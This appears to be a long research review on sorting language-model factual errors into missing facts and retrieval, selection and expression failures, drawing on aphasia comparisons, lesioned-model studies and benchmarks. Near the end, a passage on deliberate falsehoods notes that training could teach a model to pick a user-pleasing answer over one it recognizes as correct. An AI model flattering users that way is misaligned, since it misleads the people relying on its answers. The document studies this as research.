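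*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studied how facts transfer between languages by training an English model further on Persian. A fact needed a strong presence in the English data to transfer to Persian, but that was not always enough. A correct Persian answer does not necessarily show that the fact transferred, because the model may have learned it from Persian text or guessed it from associated words.

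A model may recall a fact better in another language than in English. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), all four frontier models were more accurate on questions about regional facts in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points. Poor translations of the questions could explain part of either difference, but the frontier results are hard to explain if every answer passes through English.

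Answers may also vary more in one language than in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) contrasts a model that consistently gives a wrong year in the second language with one whose answers scatter around the right year. It found that answers varied more in the second language than in the first but had the same average. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also found more variation between runs in languages with less training data. A single wrong answer may therefore mean that the model only weakly favors the right one, which is closer to a selection failure than a translation failure.

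### Names, spelling and a missing emoji

Expression failures should also be possible within one language, for example when a rare name takes many tokens to write. Wang and colleagues describe an error that looks like such a failure. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM wrote "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The two Chinese names begin with the same token, meaning "south". As with "Adam Lambert" for Adam Smith, the shared first token does not show whether the model had reached the right answer.

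Misspellings are even harder to use as evidence. A misspelled name is a factual error only if it names something else or if the question asks for the spelling. Good evidence would be a model that describes a person correctly but misspells the name, even though it can copy the name when shown it. Published experiments that trace a misspelling to a correctly retrieved meaning are hard to find.

The best-known example of a missing form is the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. When asked for one, chatbots have said that it exists and produced a string of other emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that the model builds a final state combining "seahorse" with "emoji". The readout has no matching output, so some other token gets the highest score. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that this is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model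 knows what it is trying to write but cannot write it.

That describes the wrong emoji, but not the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, which is a factual error whatever symbol follows it. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have picked up this belief from the many people who share it, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emoji. A proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. The right answer is that there is no such emoji, and a model can say that in ordinary words. The case shows that a model can build a meaning it has no output for, but that meaning is not a correct answer.

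## How far does the comparison with human speakers hold?

The distinction between choosing a word and building its form rests partly on studies of people with aphasia. Researchers have recently damaged language models on purpose, given them a test designed for people with aphasia, and compared the models' errors with those people make. If the errors are similar, theories of human speech become a better source of hypotheses about how language models make errors.

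### Naming pictures with a damaged model

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared the errors picture by picture. They used LLaVA 1.6, which connects an image encoder to Vicuna-13B, a language model with 40 layers. The model sees a picture and has to name the object in one word. To damage it, the researchers chose one layer and some of its units, and changed every weight w belonging to those units:

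w′ = w × (1 + ε)

Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. The damage is heavy even at 1.1, where about 18% of the affected weights change sign. The researchers varied the layer, the share of units, the amount of noise and the random seed, which produced 200,000 damaged versions and about 37 million naming attempts.

The researchers compared the model's responses with those of 88 people with aphasia after a stroke, who named the same 175 pictures, typically in about a dozen sessions. A classifier sorted the responses into eight categories. For each category, the researchers calculated how often each picture produced it in the patients and in the model, then correlated the two across pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean both ranked the pictures in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

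This test is stricter than comparing totals, because a model could make the right number of semantic errors on the wrong pictures. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared totals in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They found a damaged version of a model that matched at least six of seven response totals for 97.8% of 278 patients, but they could choose from 200,000 versions for each patient. With only five randomly drawn settings to choose from, the rate was 35%. It was 26% for artificial profiles that kept the range of each total but scrambled the relations between them.

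For the picture-by-picture test, Yang and colleagues based their predictions on LLaVA's design. LLaVA chooses among competing words, so pictures that make this choice hard for patients should also make it hard for the model. But LLaVA writes tokens and has no stage that assembles a word from sounds. They therefore predicted no correlation for formal errors (real words that only sound like the target) or for neologisms (invented words that do not resemble it). They made no firm prediction for two other categories.

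| Response | Example | Predicted to correlate? | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | Yes | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated word | "table" for "butterfly" | Yes | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | | Unclear | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Mixed | "rat" for "cat" | Yes | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Non-word like the target | "sheeb" for "sheep" | Unclear | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
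| Semantic | "dog" for "cat" | Yes | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Formal | "mat" for "cat" | No | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Neologism | "sassd" for "tractor" | No | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Correct answers and five types of error correlated, making six of the eight categories. Rarity does not explain the pattern, because semantic errors correlated even though they were less than half as common as formal errors.

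The correlation for correct answers was highest when the damage was in layer 22, just past the middle of the model, but stayed at about 0.48 or more from layer 20 to layer 32. The correlations for unrelated words and missing responses peaked at layers 15 and 16, for mixed errors at 21, for semantic errors at 35 and for non-words at 39. Yang and colleagues interpret the early peaks as failures to establish even a rough meaning, and the late ones as competition close to the output. But damage to an early layer also disturbs the input to every later layer, so the damaged layer may not be where the error arises.

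### How much do the correlations show?

Correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 mean that the two rankings share about 10% to 25% of their variance. Some of this overlap probably reflects how hard the pictures are in general. Pictures of stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both the patients and the model, and a hard picture can produce more errors of several kinds.

The result for non-words supports this explanation. In Dell's model, such errors come mainly from weak connections to sounds, yet they correlated with the errors of a model that has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the patients and the model fail on the same words because those words are hard overall, even though the causes of the failures differ. The same could be true of semantic errors, so a correlation alone does not show that people and the model share a stage of processing.

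The contrast with formal errors is also less sharp than it appears in the table. The intervals for semantic and formal errors overlap, and the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 when the damage was in layer 19. Chance may have inflated that figure, since it is the highest of 40 layers, but it is hard to describe as no relation. The patients and the model also tended to make different errors on the same picture. Leaving aside missing responses, the most common error on a picture was never the same for both.

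More seriously, most of the pattern disappeared when the researchers ran the same model with different software. They had written a second program to test four smaller models, in which only one or two categories correlated. When they ran the original model in that program, only one or two categories correlated there too. Most errors in this program were unrelated words, and almost none were semantic. Correct answers did correlate in all four smaller models, at 0.21 to 0.27, but the researchers had searched for the damage setting that made this correlation highest. Until someone explains why the two programs give different results, the separation between error types is a finding about one set-up.

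Picture naming also differs from factual recall because the picture supplies the object, and some of LLaVA's errors begin with failing to recognize it. Patients named the ball correctly 63% of the time, while the damaged model did so 4% of the time and mostly gave unrelated words. When an undamaged model names the wrong capital, its weights are as training left them, so this kind of noise cannot be the cause.

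### Other comparisons with aphasia

Targeted damage to a language model can produce output that resembles a particular type of aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged 2% of a model's components, chosen for their link to one type. When the components were linked to Broca's aphasia, in which speech is short and effortful, the model gave minimal or repetitive replies. Damaging those linked to Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense, led to empty or off-topic replies. Damaging the same share of components at random left conversation mostly coherent.

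The resemblance is weaker when researchers compare whole patterns of symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models of about a billion parameters and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 human texts, mostly from people with aphasia, in the same way. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human texts, while word-finding difficulty appeared in 0.3% of the outputs and 22.2% of the human texts. In a smaller set that clinicians had checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did.

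Roll and colleagues also found that damage in the first half of the model caused most problems with meaning and grammar, while symptoms resembling sound errors and halting speech peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. This looks like the order in which people choose a word and then build its form. But in a text-only test, sound errors have to be inferred from spelling, and damage can put a model into states that never occur when it runs normally.

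### Why are sound errors rare?

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared damaged models with brain scans. They trained a statistical model on 214 patients' naming errors to predict how much damage a stroke had done to each of 24 language areas. They then gave the statistical model the errors of damaged versions of LLaVA to get a prediction for an imaginary stroke. They compared this prediction with the average real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar.

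The match was better than with random groups of five patients in 67% of 1,987 damage settings for picture naming and 68% of 2,228 for sentence completion. Both rates were above chance, but the average improvement in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

The test also favours a match. The predicted damage and the five patients both depend on the same error profile, and the statistical model was trained on those patients. Any profile within the human range would probably do well, whatever produced it. Fridriksson and colleagues raise a similar concern about their finding that semantic errors and sound errors pointed to different brain areas, since the statistical model could have carried that division over from the patients. Two of the authors also own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

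The more useful finding for factual errors is that the damaged model made far fewer sound errors than the patients. Fridriksson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's use of tokens. A person assembles a word from sounds or syllables and can get one of them wrong, whereas a language model selects whole words or large fragments. Disturbing the model therefore more often produces another word.

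In the earlier study by Yang and colleagues, formal errors made up at most 8.4% of the model's responses at the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% in the patients for whom they were the main type of error. But damaging the model readily produced non-words that resembled the target, so it can go wrong partway through a word's form.

Language models also encode some information about sounds. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found internal representations of speech sounds in a small text-only Llama model, and an attention head that promotes this information in rhyming tasks. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) explains that such models have to infer pronunciation from spelling, and that how text is split into tokens affects how well they do this. Identifying a rhyme is different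 from building a word out of sounds, so a model can have information about sound and still lack the human kind of form encoding.

### What was the model trying to say?

A slip of the tongue is an error because the speaker meant to say another word. In picture-naming tasks, researchers can usually assume that the speaker meant to name the picture. With a factual question, they can look up the right answer, but the speaker may have meant to give a different one.

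Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and says "Sydney" has made a factual error but no slip. If the same person means to say "Sydney" but accidentally says "Canberra", they have made a slip, yet the answer is correct. An accuracy score counts only the first case as a mistake. A person can often clarify whether an answer was a slip by saying what they meant. A model's explanation of what it meant is more output from the same system, so researchers would have to check it against the model's internal states.

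The lack of a known intention might seem to threaten even the idea of a factual error. If a sentence had meaning only when someone intended it, a model's sentence about Sydney could not be false. Stone and Stojnić (2026) address this problem in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They set out three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbots' sentences have meaning, that a sentence has meaning only if its producer has an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim, and their argument relies on slips of the tongue:

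1. People sometimes produce words they did not intend. A speaker who means "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat".
2. The speaker has nevertheless produced the word "bat". The item that won the selection in the speaker's mental vocabulary makes it that word, together with the item's history of use, whatever the speaker intended.
3. An unintended word keeps its ordinary meaning. Someone who means "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz.
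4. Language models also select linguistic items by a mechanism, and they acquired those items from human text.
5. A model's words therefore have their ordinary meanings, and its sentences can be true or false, whether or not the model intends anything.

A critic could accept the examples but question how widely they apply. The person who says "bat" still intends to speak English and to tell someone something. The slip shows that a speaker's intention need not match every word, but it may not show that a system without any intentions can produce words. To answer this, Stone and Stojnić have to rely on the fourth premise, that the right kind of selection and history is enough.

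A critic could also dispute that premise, since a model selects tokens, which are often fragments of words. Stone and Stojnić point to evidence that models' internal states distinguish the senses of a word, such as "racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning sports equipment. They accept that some faulty outputs may contain a different word from the one they appear to contain, or no word at all.

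Emily Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's output. Stone and Stojnić object that this view would also deprive some human messages of meaning. Suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient has followed the message as written, although the doctor did not mean it that way. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots do have intentions, but Stone and Stojnić respond that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what those intentions would consist of.

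If the argument succeeds, a model can make a factual error without meaning anything by what it says. That is enough to let us check its answers against the facts. But a slip requires the speaker to have intended a different word, and the argument doesn't show that a model intended one. Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave open whether a chatbot means what its sentences say.

Researchers who want to call an error a selection failure therefore need a substitute for the intention. They could use the answer that the model's internal state supports before it writes, provided that changing this state changes the output. They could also use the answer the model gives most often, or the one it gives when the question has a different format. These answers can differ, since a model might write "Sydney" in seven samples out of ten and still answer "Canberra" whenever the prompt ends with "The answer is".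 Researchers have to say which substitute they use, because the same output could count as a selection failure under one and as the model's normal answer under another.

### Other differences between speakers and models

In Levelt's model, a speaker selects a word once and then builds its form, whereas a language model runs through all its layers for every token. After it writes "Adam", the next pass can retrieve more about Adam Smith or switch to Adam Lambert. The model can therefore alternate between choosing a person and spelling out a name within one answer. If the whole answer is a single token, the final choice settles both its meaning and its form. Models may still plan ahead. McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found evidence of circuits for planning rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

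Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so LLaVA has no equivalent of the feedback from sounds to words in Dell's model. It still made mixed errors, often on the same pictures as the patients, so mixed errors can occur without feedback. Feedback may still make them more common in people, as it does in Dell's model.

Another difference is that noise affects every unit at every step in Dell's model, whereas an undamaged language model is random only when it draws a token. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, so the model will normally give the same wrong answer each time it gets the same prompt. Such an error is more like a lasting gap in knowledge or a stable impairment than an occasional slip. An error that appears in three samples out of ten is as irregular as a slip, but it comes from the token draw and need not involve any disturbance in retrieval.

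Researchers can start a model from exactly the same state a thousand times, so they can estimate its whole range of answers to one question. A person who tries again remembers the first attempt, and may be tired or may have found the word in the meantime, so studies of aphasia usually have to pool responses to many pictures to get a comparable distribution.

### Which parts of the human models can guide research?

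Competition between related candidates is the most useful hypothesis to borrow from research on human speakers. It predicts that wrong answers tend to be close in meaning to the right one, and that questions with many close alternatives produce more errors. Researchers can test both predictions on undamaged models. The predictions about delay do not carry over, because a model uses the same number of layers for each token whether or not there is a strong competitor.

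The distinction between a lost word and an inaccessible one also carries over to language models, as does the method of retesting a failed item with a cue. Neither depends on sounds or on a particular theory of how people speak. The cue experiments show the method's main limitation: a cue can help a model either remember the answer or guess it.

There is less evidence that models have a separate step for putting an answer into words. The translation experiments give some reason to look for such a step when the question requires a particular language, but they do not show that every answer passes through it. The aphasia comparisons do not require a lemma (a representation of a word that is separate from its sound), and psychologists still dispute whether even people have lemmas.

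A classification for text models should leave out sound assembly, syllable building and feedback from sounds to words. It also shouldn't infer the stage from the type of error. When a person says "mat" for "cat", the error can be evidence of trouble with sounds, but a language model's wrong name may resemble the right one only because the two share a first token. A wrong answer with a related meaning could come from a missing fact, a retrieval failure or a selection failure.

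## What classification by stage does the evidence support?

The experiments on language models support four classes of factual error by stage: missing facts, retrieval failures, selection failures and expression failures. A fifth class, failure to catch the error, covers wrong answers that a model can identify as wrong but does not correct. The classification in the table combines separate studies, and no experiment has yet applied all of these tests to the same errors. Some classes have much better evidence than others.

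| Class | What goes wrong | Nearest human counterpart | Behavioural test | Internal test | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | No test in use shows that the model has stored the fact | Never having learned a fact, or having lost it | The model fails the question, the source passage, the cue and sampled reasoning | No lens or probe ranks the answer above decoys | Fair for large sets of facts, weak for any single fact |
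| Retrieval failure | The model has stored the fact, but the question does not bring the answer into its computation | Failing to recall a known fact, or having a word on the tip of the tongue | The model fails the question but completes the source passage or succeeds with reasoning | The answer is weak or absent on the failing prompt and strong on a successful one | Good that such errors occur, weaker on how often |
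| Selection failure | The right answer is present, but a competing answer wins | Saying "dog" for "cat" | The right answer appears in some samples or in another format | The full right answer has substantial probability, and changing the state that supports it changes the output | Good for some close contests, weak for most reported totals |
| Expression failure | The model reaches the right meaning, but its words do not convey it | Choosing the right word but building the wrong form | The model answers correctly in another language and can translate the answer | The state behind the error yields the right meaning in a prompt that asks for a definition | Fair for translation in small models, very weak within one language |
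| Failure to catch the error | The model leaves a wrong answer standing although it can recognize it as wrong | Not noticing a slip | The model rejects its own answer when asked to check it | A signal of error is present, but the model does not act on it | Weak, because the signal may only reflect a hard question |

Failure to catch an error is always an additional label, because an earlier step must already have produced the wrong answer. It is also hard to establish, because a signal that seems to show a model detecting its own mistake may only reflect the difficulty of the question. In *Knowing Without Naming*, for example, the share of five other models that failed on a word predicted a model's own failure better than any probe of its internal state did.

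### Where models of speaking draw the line

The table separates retrieval from selection, but models of speaking put activating the right word and choosing it over its rivals in the same stage. *Incremental Phonological Encoding during Unscripted Sentence Production* describes lexical selection as running from the first activation of candidate lemmas to the choice of one. *Early and Late Effects of Semantic Distractors on Electroencephalographic Responses* notes that psychologists even disagree about whether the active words compete.

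Following these models would merge retrieval failures and selection failures into one class. Researchers would then have to show only that the model had stored the fact and gave an answer with a different meaning, not how far it got toward producing the right answer, which is the hardest part to measure. But the merged class would group a model that almost wrote "Canberra" with one that gave it hardly any probability.

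A stricter reading of the human models places most factual errors before word selection. *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* describes speakers as deciding which concepts to express before they select words. Someone who thinks of Sydney when asked for Australia's capital has therefore gone wrong before choosing any word. Lemma selection fails only if the person has Canberra in mind and says "Sydney". The table counts this as an expression failure because the person had the right meaning in mind. On this reading, retrieval and selection failures both belong to deciding what to say, and expression failures divide into choosing the wrong word and building the wrong form. Saying "dog" for "cat" resembles a selection failure because related candidates compete in both, but it occurs later, when the speaker chooses a word. Picture naming doesn't reveal this difference because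 the picture supplies the concept.

### One wrong answer, test by test

Suppose a researcher asks an open model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". The test results below are invented, but each test resembles one that researchers have used.

1. The researcher repeats the question. The model writes "Sydney" under greedy decoding and in 11 of 20 samples, and "Canberra" in 8. "Sydney" is not another accepted name for the capital, so this is a real factual error.
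2. The researcher supplies a passage about the move of the federal parliament from Melbourne in 1927, which stops before it names the new seat. The model continues with "Canberra" in all eight attempts, and a much smaller model usually fails. The model has very probably stored the fact. If this and the other storage tests had failed, the label would be a missing fact.
3. The researcher examines the middle layers on the original question. "Canberra" ranks above Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, and removing the direction that represents it lowers its final score. The question has brought the answer into the computation. Without such a signal, the error would probably be a retrieval failure.
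4. At the output, "Can" has a probability of 0.40 and "berra" follows it with a probability of 0.95, so the full name has a probability of 0.38. "Sydney" has 0.55. Checking the second token matters because "Can" could also begin "Cannes".
5. The researcher copies a late state from the failing run into a prompt that asks for a description of the city. The model describes a harbour and an opera house, so the state represents Sydney. The label is a selection failure. A description of an inland city with the national parliament would have pointed to an expression failure.
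6. The researcher asks the model to check its answer, and it accepts "Sydney". Nothing suggests that it could have caught the error, so it gets no second label.

The fifth step is the least tried, since Dumas and colleagues copied only states from successful cases.

A different set of outcomes would give two labels. Suppose the model completes the passage as before, but on the original question "Canberra" barely outranks the other cities in the middle layers and ends with a probability of 0.15. When the prompt ends with "The answer is", the middle-layer signal for "Canberra" is much stronger and the model answers correctly. Copying the middle-layer state from the successful prompt repairs the error, but so does copying only the outputs of the late MLPs. On the original question, the model retrieved the answer too weakly, and a competing answer then outranked it. The error is partly a retrieval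 failure and partly a selection failure, so a single label would leave out part of the result. This pattern is realistic, since Ruscio and Thompson found that both kinds of copying often worked.

### Sorting by question or by wording

One benchmark that sorts errors by stage assigns the class before any model answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested 24 models on 9,448 items from 65 tasks. They distinguish three stages (memory, instruction and reasoning) and four kinds of failure:

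- a knowledge error, when the model has stored incorrect or outdated information;
- missing knowledge, when it lacks the information the question needs;
- a reasoning error, when it has the facts but combines them wrongly;
- an instruction-following error, when it breaks an explicit constraint, such as a length limit.

Each task is meant to provoke one kind of failure. The tasks for missing knowledge include ones about recent news, private information and invented entities, while those for knowledge errors include 471 questions from TruthfulQA. Each wrong answer gets the label of its task, and nobody examines it to see what went wrong. A wrong answer to one of the TruthfulQA questions therefore counts as a knowledge error even if the model would answer correctly in another format.

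Error rates averaged over the four kinds ranged from 13.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 32.0% for Llama 3 8B. Rates for missing knowledge were mostly low. GPT-5.2's, for example, was 5.6%, compared with 17.8% for its knowledge errors. Many of the missing-knowledge questions concern things the models could not have learned, so a low rate probably reflects how well a model handles such questions and does not show that it is missing few facts.

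PRISM covers reasoning and instructions, which the five classes leave out, but it does not separate the steps of recall. Wu and colleagues' discussion of missing knowledge includes cases where the knowledge exists "but is not effectively retrieved", so it groups missing facts with retrieval failures. PRISM has no separate category for selection failures. An answer in the wrong language would count as an instruction-following error, since PRISM has separate tasks that require German, French, Chinese and other languages.

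One result suggests that the categories measure different things. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems, its error rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. Its knowledge errors rose from 43.2% to 67.0%, its missing-knowledge errors from 12.0% to 29.6% and its instruction-following errors from 35.3% to 61.9%. Reasoning errors can therefore fall while the others rise. But the other three rates rose together, so the experiment gives no reason to think that memory and instruction-following fail separately.

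Classifications by content use only the text of an answer and sometimes the prompt or a reference. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that seems credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to its context, and divides it into 11 types. Seven concern faithfulness to the prompt or consistency within the answer, and four concern facts. One type is the "factual recall error", a wrong fact that arises because the model fails to recall or access knowledge. The paper's example is a list of pre-trained language models that includes TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words.

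Xu and colleagues made their data by having GPT-4o insert errors that fitted each definition into correct answers, so the examples labelled "factual recall errors" did not come from failures of recall. The resulting detector identified the exact type for 83% of the test items, including items with no error. However, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 35.9 for factual recall errors and 26.9 for factual inference errors, which involve confused or misinterpreted facts. The detector often labelled both types as correct text, and it confused them with each other. A list of the same form could come from a model that had never stored what TF-IDF is or from one that had failed to retrieve it, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

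*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a simpler division based on behaviour. An error is a "confabulation" if the model stays wrong no matter what is changed at the time of use, and a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly without further training. The second category combines retrieval, selection and expression failures, and researchers can apply it to models whose internal states they cannot see. Confabulation is harder to establish because nobody can try every possible change. The definitions also have to exclude changes that supply the answer, because otherwise almost any error would count as a semantic illusion.

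### Knowing two facts but not applying them together

The stage tests assume that an answer depends on one fact. The Scientist QA test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 2,925 questions that require comparing two similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, plus a detail that rules one out. In an example of the format, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Separate questions test whether the model knows the relevant fact about each scientist.

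The table gives results for five of the eight model settings, where "low" and "high" refer to the amount of reasoning.

| Model | Wrong answers | Questions with both facts known | Wrong when both facts known | Share of wrong answers with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
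| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Across all eight settings, models knew both facts in 36% to 80% of their errors. That share depends partly on how much a model knows overall. Gemini knew both facts for almost every question, so most of its errors were bound to be on questions where it knew both. The fourth column is more informative. DeepSeek was wrong on 34.5% of questions when it knew both facts and on 41.3% of the others, so knowing them helped it little. For Claude with high reasoning, the figures were 2.6% and 28.9%.

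When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. This suggests the models could compare facts they were given. The improvement fits a retrieval failure, in which the long description did not trigger recall of the decisive fact, although the separate question did. It also fits a selection failure, because the profiles could have strengthened a fact that the model had retrieved but given too little weight. The study did not examine internal states, and looking for the right name in them would do little to distinguish these explanations, since the prompt contains both names.

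Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training data. In their mathematical model, the odds of a wrong answer satisfy approximately

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ π(wrong association) / π(right association)

where π is how often each association occurs in training. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates. That is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail, which is what the theory is meant to explain. The researchers could not measure the training frequencies either. When they used fame as a rough substitute, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant association is between a scientist and a particular attribute, which remains possible but untested.

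Errors in which a model knows the facts needed for a comparison but still gets it wrong need a separate category, failure to apply known facts together, until someone traces the decisive fact through the model during the comparison.

### Evidence in the prompt that goes unused

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is in the prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, added hundreds of tokens of filler, and asked for the first value. They divided errors using two differences between logits:

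gate gap = highest logit of any candidate value − highest logit of any other token

value gap = logit of the right value − highest logit of any wrong value

The model gives no value when the gate gap is negative, and the wrong value when the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative. Wrong values made up 65% to 100% of errors in this task, depending on the model and the distance. At 256 filler tokens, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B's last layer found the right value in 74% of these wrong-value cases, compared with about 2% by chance.

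These are not factual errors in the sense used here, because the values are arbitrary and do not describe the world. The second kind does resemble a selection failure, except that the answer comes from the prompt rather than the model's parameters. Repeating the right value at intervals raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at 1,024 filler tokens. This improvement does not show that the model had the value available at the end, since repetition also makes the value easier to retrieve.

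The gate gap would also be useful in tests of factual recall. A model that begins with a line break or a phrase such as "The city of" has not yet given an answer, but a test that checks only the first token could misclassify this as a selection failure.

Models can fail to use evidence even when it is close to the question. Hu and colleagues also asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The models had all the information they needed, so a test for stored facts would not explain these errors.

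### Learned falsehoods and deliberate ones

A model may have learned that Sydney is Australia's capital from texts that say so. If it never stored the right answer, the error counts as a missing fact, but that label is misleading because the model has stored something false, which it may repeat consistently in every format. If it stored both answers, the error may be a selection failure. The usual storage test would not reveal the difference, because it uses only accurate passages. Researchers would also have to check whether the model completes passages that state the falsehood, and whether it treats them as true or as a common mistake. Wu and colleagues' term "knowledge errors" can at least be used for stored falsehoods, although their test does not examine what each model has stored.

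Knowingly false statements are a different problem. Suppose a user asks a model to play a character who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model might have stored "Canberra", retrieved it and given it substantial probability, and still write "Sydney". The tests above would classify this as a selection failure, even though the model did what the user asked. They would also do so if training had taught a model to choose an answer that pleased the user over one it could recognize as correct.

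A person who lies says the word they intended, unlike a person who makes a slip. Researchers cannot observe a model's intention directly, but they can remove the instruction or incentive that may have led to the false answer and ask again. If the model then reliably gives the right answer, something in the original situation favoured the false one, and the error can be explained without a malfunction in selection. This test is imperfect because changing the prompt can also fix a retrieval failure. A better test would compare the result with that of an equally large change to the prompt that left the incentive in place.

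### Are the stages separate or matters of degree?

Most of the tests turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a model passes a storage test if it gives five right answers out of eight, but fails if it gives four. The researchers found that their main results did not depend on this threshold, but the label for a fact near it could easily change. The share of errors in which Yeom and colleagues counted the right answer as available also depended on their probability threshold.

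Some errors also depend on very small differences in probability. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) describes how GPT-2, asked for the capital of Spain, wrote "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain." After "The city of", "Barcelona" was only 1.15 times as likely as "Madrid". A slightly different prompt could have produced the right answer with almost no change in what the model had retrieved. Once the model had written "Barcelona", ordinary decoding could not go back and replace it.

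An error's class can also be a weak predictor of its behaviour. Sok and colleagues separated errors in which one of the model's top-ranked first tokens could begin the right answer from errors in which none could. If the two groups differed as much as selection and retrieval failures are supposed to, a cue should affect them very differently. In two Llama models, supplying the right first token corrected about half of the first group and 40% to 45% of the second. In about a quarter of the second group, at least one of the top-ranked first tokens led to a correct answer anyway, perhaps through another name or an introductory phrase. The lack of an expected first token is therefore poor evidence that the answer itself was absent.

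Damaged models show a similar gradation. When Yang and colleagues disrupted LLaVA, they measured how evenly it spread probability over its vocabulary, on a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally likely. The average was 0.27 for correct names, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words and 0.83 for invented words. The kinds of error formed a continuum, with no obvious gap between those that people make when choosing words and those they make when building sounds.

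A gradual measurement does not rule out separate stages. *Investigating the flow of information during speaking* distinguishes discrete models of word production from cascading ones, and both have more than one stage. Levelt's 1999 theory is discrete. *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages* explains that in a cascading model, related words that the speaker does not select can also activate their sounds. Choosing a word and building its form overlap in time in such a model, but they remain different processes that can fail for different reasons.

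For language models, the best evidence of this kind separates retrieval from expression. Lu and colleagues added their translation vector at layer 21, so it could not alter what the model had retrieved in earlier layers, but it still raised the share of correct English answers that the model then expressed in the required language. A double dissociation would also need a change that improves retrieval without affecting translation. Their recall vector is a candidate, but it acts at layer 3, so its effects could reach every later step.

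Studies have not yet shown even half of such a dissociation between retrieval and selection. Repairs in the middle layers can strengthen the right answer at the output, and repairs near the output can make up for weak retrieval. Researchers who have only a model's written answers therefore have good reason to merge these two classes, as models of speech production do, and to report how often the right answer appeared under each condition.

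## Do errors from different stages leave different warning signs?

The tests in the classification above compare a model's answer or internal state with the right answer. A detector has to work without the right answer, so most detectors measure how uncertain the model seems. If errors from different stages came with different kinds of uncertainty, a detector could identify the stage of an error as well as its presence.

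### What the main detectors measure

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. H is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads. Simpler measures use the probability of the first answer token, or its lead over the next most likely token. That lead is similar to the conflict signal Nozari and colleagues proposed for human speakers. These measures need only one run of the model, but they treat two spellings of the same answer as competing answers.

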